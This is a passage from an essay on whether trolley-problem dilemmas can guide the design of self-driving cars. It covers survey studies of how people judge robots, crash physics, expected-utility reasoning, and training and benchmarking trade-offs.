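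Psychologists have tested whether people judge machines and humans by the same norms. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people were more willing to impose a sacrifice on algorithms than on human drivers. Bertram Malle and colleagues compared the two more directly in 2015, using a story in which a runaway train in a coal mine threatens four miners and either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can divert it towards a single miner. In one experiment, more people thought it wrong for the man to divert the train (49 per cent) than to do nothing (15 per cent). For the robot, more people thought it wrong to do nothing (30 per cent) than to divert the train (13 per cent).

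In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle then changed the story so that the single miner's death was a means of saving the others, because hitting him would slow the train. They told 199 people recruited online what the man or the robot had decided. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame it deserved, then judged the other agent in the same position.

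| Share who judged it morally wrong | Man diverts the train | Man does nothing | Robot diverts the train | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues' experiment | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Scheutz and Malle, man judged first | 39% | 14% | 24% | 16% |
| Scheutz and Malle, robot judged first | 39% | 35% | 33% | 18% |

When Scheutz and Malle compared only people's first judgements, they found no significant difference between the man and the robot. Overall, 36 per cent of people thought it was wrong to divert the train and 16 per cent thought it was wrong to do nothing. Blame followed the same pattern, averaging 41.6 out of 100 for diverting the train and 21.5 for doing nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people apply different norms to robots when a death is a side effect, but similar norms when it is a means.

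That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 50 people gave a first judgement on each combination of agent and decision. The study was large enough to detect a difference as big as the one Malle and colleagues found, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge that people could have read the earlier story either way, and that the new one also put more emphasis on saving lives.

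Even a large and reliable difference would not settle what cars should do. Someone who blames a robot less for killing a miner may think that robots can't be blamed, as Talbot and colleagues do, and still think it wrong to build one that kills. The questions were about the robot's decision, not the engineer's. Even if most people did approve of such a robot, the miner could still ask why their approval justifies killing him.

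The table shows that people's expectations were unsettled, so their answers may be of limited use even for Woollard's conventions, which have to be ones that people can understand and rely on. When participants judged the man first, 14 per cent thought it wrong for him to do nothing. The figure was 35 per cent among those who had just judged a robot that did nothing.

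## Can verdicts on single cases guide a design for millions of cases?

Even if everyone agreed on what a car should do when it must hit either five people or one, an engineer would still need to know whether cars face such emergencies often enough to matter, and how preparing for them would affect the rest of the driving. Many critics conclude that such dilemmas, known as trolley cases, are useless for design. Keeling defends them against four objections. One, the Wrong Question Argument, concerns who should decide. The other three concern whether an engineer can learn anything from a verdict on an imagined crash.

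### Emergencies that may never happen

People in the industry often say that trolley cases won't arise. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. He thinks that, in theory, a self-driving car could always prevent a crash. The French site was sceptical, and his claim is too strong for the cars now on the road, since the one in Santa Monica braked hard and still hit the child. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, only doubts that any driver or car will ever have to solve a trolley problem.

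Himmelreich supports that doubt by arguing that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to face one is unlikely to have the control to choose.

A rough calculation supports half of this. Suppose a car takes 0.4 seconds to react and can brake at 10 metres per second squared. To avoid a person in the middle of its path, it must move 1.3 metres sideways, and it can brake at only 8 metres per second squared while swerving.

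| Speed | Braking avoids the person from | Swerving avoids the person from | Range where only swerving works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | 7.1 m | none |
| 50 km/h | 15.2 m | 13.0 m | about 2 m |
| 100 km/h | 49.7 m | 27.7 m | about 22 m |

At 30 km/h, a car that has room to swerve also has room to stop. At 50 km/h, it has a real choice only if the person appears between 13 and 15 metres ahead, and the choice is a dilemma only if somebody else is in the space beside the car. At 100 km/h the range is much wider, which counts against the claim that fast cars can't choose. But the calculation makes swerving look easier than it is, because it ignores the time a car takes to start turning and the danger of a skid.

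Even if such choices are possible, they may be very rare. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites official figures of 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. If one death in a hundred came from an emergency in which the driver could have chosen whom to hit, there would be about 390 such deaths a year, or roughly one a day. Waymo's fleet drove 17 million miles a month in early 2026. At that mileage and the same death rate, a fleet would have one such death about every 41 years, so a single company might never encounter a case.

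Keeling's defence doesn't depend on these numbers. He argues that even if no car ever met a trolley case, the cases could still be relevant. To conclude otherwise, a critic must assume that an imagined case matters to design only if cars will meet it, and Keeling rejects that assumption by comparing trolley cases with the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature to the amount of gas. It assumes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts the behavior of many real gases. Similarly, a trolley case leaves out almost everything except one or two features of an act, so that people can see how those features affect whether the act is permissible.

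Keeling uses this reply against Julian De Freitas and two co-authors, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas won't help cars achieve it. He agrees that the cases won't make cars safer, but says this objection is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. The cases bear on what the goal should be. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the surgeon in the hospital case ought to take the healthy man's organs. Most people reject that, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, and it may also matter on the road.

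One weakness of the comparison with physics is that nobody can test a verdict on a trolley case by measuring whether a real swerve was permissible. Chemists can measure real gases, so they know where the gas law fails, for example at very high pressure. Keeling reasonably asks critics to show why a feature that matters in the imagined case would stop mattering in traffic, and some have tried.

### Risk and responsibility

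In 2016 Nyholm and Smids pointed to two differences between trolley cases and real crashes. A car has only probabilities to work with, and they thought reasoning about risk was "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm recalls that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the footbridge, and that their teachers usually tell them to set the question aside. Nobody can set aside the question of responsibility after a real crash. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in 2016. Later that year, Tesla denied any responsibility for the death of a man whose car, running on Autopilot, had failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky.

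Keeling replies that a feature either matters morally or it doesn't, and that finding further features can't make it matter less. This seems too quick, because features can interact. The number of people in danger normally matters. But in Kauppinen's case, three friends jump a wall into the road, and their greater number doesn't justify steering at a man on the footpath, because they created the danger. Someone who had considered only cases where everyone was equally innocent would give numbers too much weight here.

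His reply about risk is better. It uses the standard theory of rational choice, in which the car picks the action with the highest

expected utility = Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out, and cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of confidence in it. The outcome of the action in that world is xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so u can assign a lower value to killing a person than to letting one die. The car's uncertainty affects only cr. Trolley cases help people work out u, which they need before they can calculate expected utility.

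In an invented example, a car has a 15 per cent chance of killing someone in the road if it brakes, and a 10 per cent chance of killing someone on the pavement if it swerves. If every death counts as −1, braking scores −0.15 and swerving −0.10, so the car swerves. The designers then consider an imagined case whose outcomes are known for sure, and it convinces them that running down someone on the pavement is twice as bad as running down someone in the road. Swerving now scores −0.20, so the car brakes, although the probabilities are the same.

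But how people share a risk also matters, since a danger is harder to justify to a few cyclists who bear all of it than to a whole city that shares it. Keeling could include fairness in u, but designers can't learn how much fairness is worth from a case in which everyone's fate is certain, because nobody in it faces a mere chance of harm. They would need imagined cases about chances, which aren't hard to invent. Basl and Behrends, for example, suggest a switch with an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley.

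Nyholm now thinks comparing real crashes with trolley cases is useful even to people who reject the comparison, because listing the differences helps them identify what matters in a real crash. He recommends it as one method among several.

### Teaching a verdict to a network

A trolley verdict might be that a car that must hit either five people or one should hit the one. Programmers can write that instruction into software that follows explicit rules, but Himmelreich points out that much of today's software consists of neural networks, which contain no such rules.

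According to Roff, to teach the verdict to a learning system, developers would have to put it through many versions of the dilemma, hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, and reward the right answer, so they would need to know the right answer already. Learning also takes many mistakes. Roff cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a flying robot crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Even after training, a new emergency could still confuse the car, because trolley cases are by nature unusual.

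Roff adds that people who already have a moral theory don't need the cases. A utilitarian will save the five, and someone who thinks killing is always forbidden will refuse to kill the one. That is true, but many people use the cases to decide which theory to believe. The case of the surgeon who could save five patients by killing one is a standard reason for doubting utilitarianism.

Keeling accepts much of the engineering objection. He calls it "decisive" against algorithms such as Leben's, which take a description of a crash and return the permitted manoeuvres. In a real crash, even the number of people involved may be uncertain. But he argues that a trolley case can support a criterion of rightness without supplying a decision procedure. A utilitarian can believe that good results make an act right and still advise people to act from gratitude or kindness instead of calculating. Similarly,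 philosophers could use cases to work out what matters in a crash, and engineers could take account of it in their technical choices. Keeling's example of something that might matter is Kamm's distinction between turning a danger away from people and using somebody's death to stop it.

He may have conceded too much, because modern planners can still use written rules. Geisslinger's planner scores paths with an explicit formula based on estimated risks, and Waymo's checking layer can block a path that the learned model generates. These examples don't show that a car can recognise a dilemma in half a second.

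The more serious difficulty is that engineers who know what matters in a crash still have to decide how much effort to spend on crashes, because they also have to design everything else the car does.

### Two programmers and one training set

Basl and Behrends think both sides have misunderstood what designers choose. They compare training a network to training a dog. A trainer can't wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit", so they arrange situations, reward the right response, and hope the dog will obey in new ones too. Similarly, a car's designers choose a training regime, and the car's behaviour in any particular crash depends on that regime as a whole.

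They imagine two programmers on the same team. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving, because unavoidable crashes are so rare. The other wants to devote half the training data to such crashes, because doing the right thing in them is so important. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might put it in more emergencies.

Suppose a trolley case has convinced both programmers that they should save as many lives as possible. Suppose also that the fleet will face ten dilemmas, and in each one a car must hit either five people or one.

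| Training regime | Deaths in ordinary driving | Deaths in the ten dilemmas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving only | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Half the data on dilemmas | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Cars trained only on ordinary driving hit the five people every time, which both programmers consider the wrong choice. But anyone who wants the fewest deaths should still train cars this way, because it saves 60 lives overall. The programmers drew their principle from the trolley case, but by that principle they should not train the car to follow their verdict on that case.

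This further supports Jaques's doubts about starting from single crashes. The rule about motorcyclists' helmets failed because riders responded to it. A rule for dilemmas, however, may be good and still not be worth teaching, because teaching it uses training that would have prevented more deaths in other situations.

The result depends on three quantities: the number of dilemmas (D), the lives saved by handling each one correctly (s), and the extra deaths in ordinary driving (C). Training for dilemmas reduces total deaths only if

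D × s > C

In the example, D × s is 40 and C is 100. If C stayed at 100, 26 dilemmas would be enough to justify the training.

Basl and Behrends assumed this trade-off rather than measuring it. They also acknowledge that there are ways to influence what a car does in a dilemma other than adding dilemmas to its training data. A separate module, like the one the Stony Brook team designed for unavoidable collisions, could handle dilemmas without changing the ordinary training. If it worked perfectly, deaths would fall to 910. But it would first have to recognise a dilemma, and every false alarm would take control away from a planner that was doing well. The module would still be worth having if false alarms caused fewer than 40 deaths.

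Someone who believes in rights may object to deciding by total deaths. Suppose the car's mistake in each dilemma is to mount the pavement and kill five people there, which Lawlor would forbid whatever the totals. But the cars would also cause the extra 100 deaths under the other regime, so the makers can't say they merely let those people die. If the makers are like Foot's tram driver, who will injure someone whatever he does, Foot's reasoning seems to favour the regime with fewer deaths.

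### Whether reactions to cases deserve trust

All these arguments assume that people's reactions to imagined cases reveal something about morality. The trolley literature gives reason to doubt this. Philosophers have spent about half a century looking for a moral difference that would justify people's opposite reactions to the switch and footbridge cases, and no proposal has convinced most of them.

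Some of the reactions are also odd. Joshua Greene found that most people asked about a variation on the footbridge case accept killing the man if a switch drops him through a trapdoor. His death is a means of stopping the trolley whether he is pushed or dropped, and it is hard to see why a trapdoor should make that acceptable. Kamm disagrees with the majority and condemns dropping a man from a bridge by pressing a button. Shelly Kagan suspects that any principle that matched people's reactions to all the trolley cases would be messy and full of distinctions that seem morally irrelevant.

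If Kagan is right, the most likely lesson of the trolley literature is that we should distrust our reactions to particular cases, including trolley-like cases about self-driving cars. Designers should then rely on more general judgements, such as that it is worse to kill many people than a few, or that people in cars should not shift danger onto pedestrians and cyclists. The Moral Machine's forty million answers would carry little moral weight, because they are reactions to particular crashes. More realistic cases might not help much, since people find risk hard to judge.

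This is a good reason for caution, but not for ignoring every reaction. General judgements conflict too. If a car could save two passengers by endangering one cyclist, the two judgements above would support different choices, and it is hard to decide between them without thinking about an example. Some reactions are also more stable than others. On the Moral Machine's sliders, the preference for saving more lives survived, but the one for high-status people did not. A sensible test is whether a reaction persists when someone changes a detail that clearly shouldn't matter. The reaction to the footbridge case fails that test if a trapdoor is such a detail.

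### Dilemmas as a test of the software

LaCroix objects specifically to using dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data and a way of scoring performance on it. For example, a program might correctly label 85 per cent of the images in a standard collection, and other developers would then try to beat that score. If the Moral Machine served as a benchmark, the data would be the visitors' answers, and a car's score would show how closely its choices matched them.

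LaCroix calls this a category mistake. The images have correct labels, but philosophers design dilemmas to be hard, and use them to explore why people's intuitions change from one case to the next. They learn that if people react in a certain way, a certain principle may explain why. A car with a high score would make the choices that people in the survey preferred, but that wouldn't make it ethical. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) likewise calls the Moral Machine's data a "mere proxy" and notes that companies have a commercial interest in products that people believe to be moral. A carmaker could advertise a high score as proof of good ethics.

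People who think there are no objective moral facts may reply that public agreement is the best available target. LaCroix accepts this but objects that researchers often measure public opinion and present the result as a measure of ethics.

LaCroix also says that dilemmas have no right answer by design, which is a stronger claim than the objection requires. A question can be hard and still have a right answer. The objection holds as long as nobody has established the right answer, and LaCroix accepts that dilemmas could serve as a test if somebody proved utilitarianism correct.

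A regulator could also use simulated dilemmas without knowing which choice is morally better. To enforce the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, it could run the same emergency twice, once with an old pedestrian and once with a young one, and check whether the car takes a different path.

### From a case to a driving policy

Single cases can show designers what matters, but they don't by themselves determine how the car should behave. For example, Lawlor's case of the two people blown off the pavement by the wind suggests that a planner is missing something if it treats an occupied pavement as just another lane.

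The planner's makers could still correct it in several ways. They could forbid the car to mount an occupied pavement, add a penalty for doing so, or slow the car down on busy streets so that the question seldom arises. The best choice depends on how well the sensors recognise a pavement, how pedestrians respond, and how the change affects the rest of the driving. The case includes none of this information, so it is better for ruling out designs than for choosing between those that remain.

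Philosophers can narrow the gap by imagining programs instead of single manoeuvres. In 1996, Kamm described an ambulance that drives itself. Its makers must program it either always to put speed first when it carries dying patients, even if it runs into pedestrians, or never to do so. This is much closer to a designer's real decision than a choice between two tracks, but the example doesn't specify how many patients and pedestrians would die under each program.

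Evidence about real crashes would help settle how much dilemmas matter. Investigators could take a large sample of collisions that a car could no longer avoid by braking and reconstruct which other manoeuvres were possible, who was in each path, and how accurately the car had estimated the danger. If almost none of the collisions offered a choice of victims, or if the cars' estimates were too poor to act on, the industry would be right to concentrate on prevention. If such choices were fairly common on fast roads, ignoring them would be much harder to justify.

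Developers could measure the training trade-off by training two copies of the same system on the same amount of data, with dilemmas in only one of the training sets, and comparing the copies on identical simulated roads. A difference as large as 900 deaths against 1,000 would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, but detecting a smaller one would take a larger simulation. Practising emergencies might improve ordinary driving, in which case Basl and Behrends's first programmer would lose the argument. If it made ordinary driving much worse, even people who were sure of their verdicts would have good reason to leave them out of the training. Kagan's doubts would remain either way, because they concern whether the verdicts are right.
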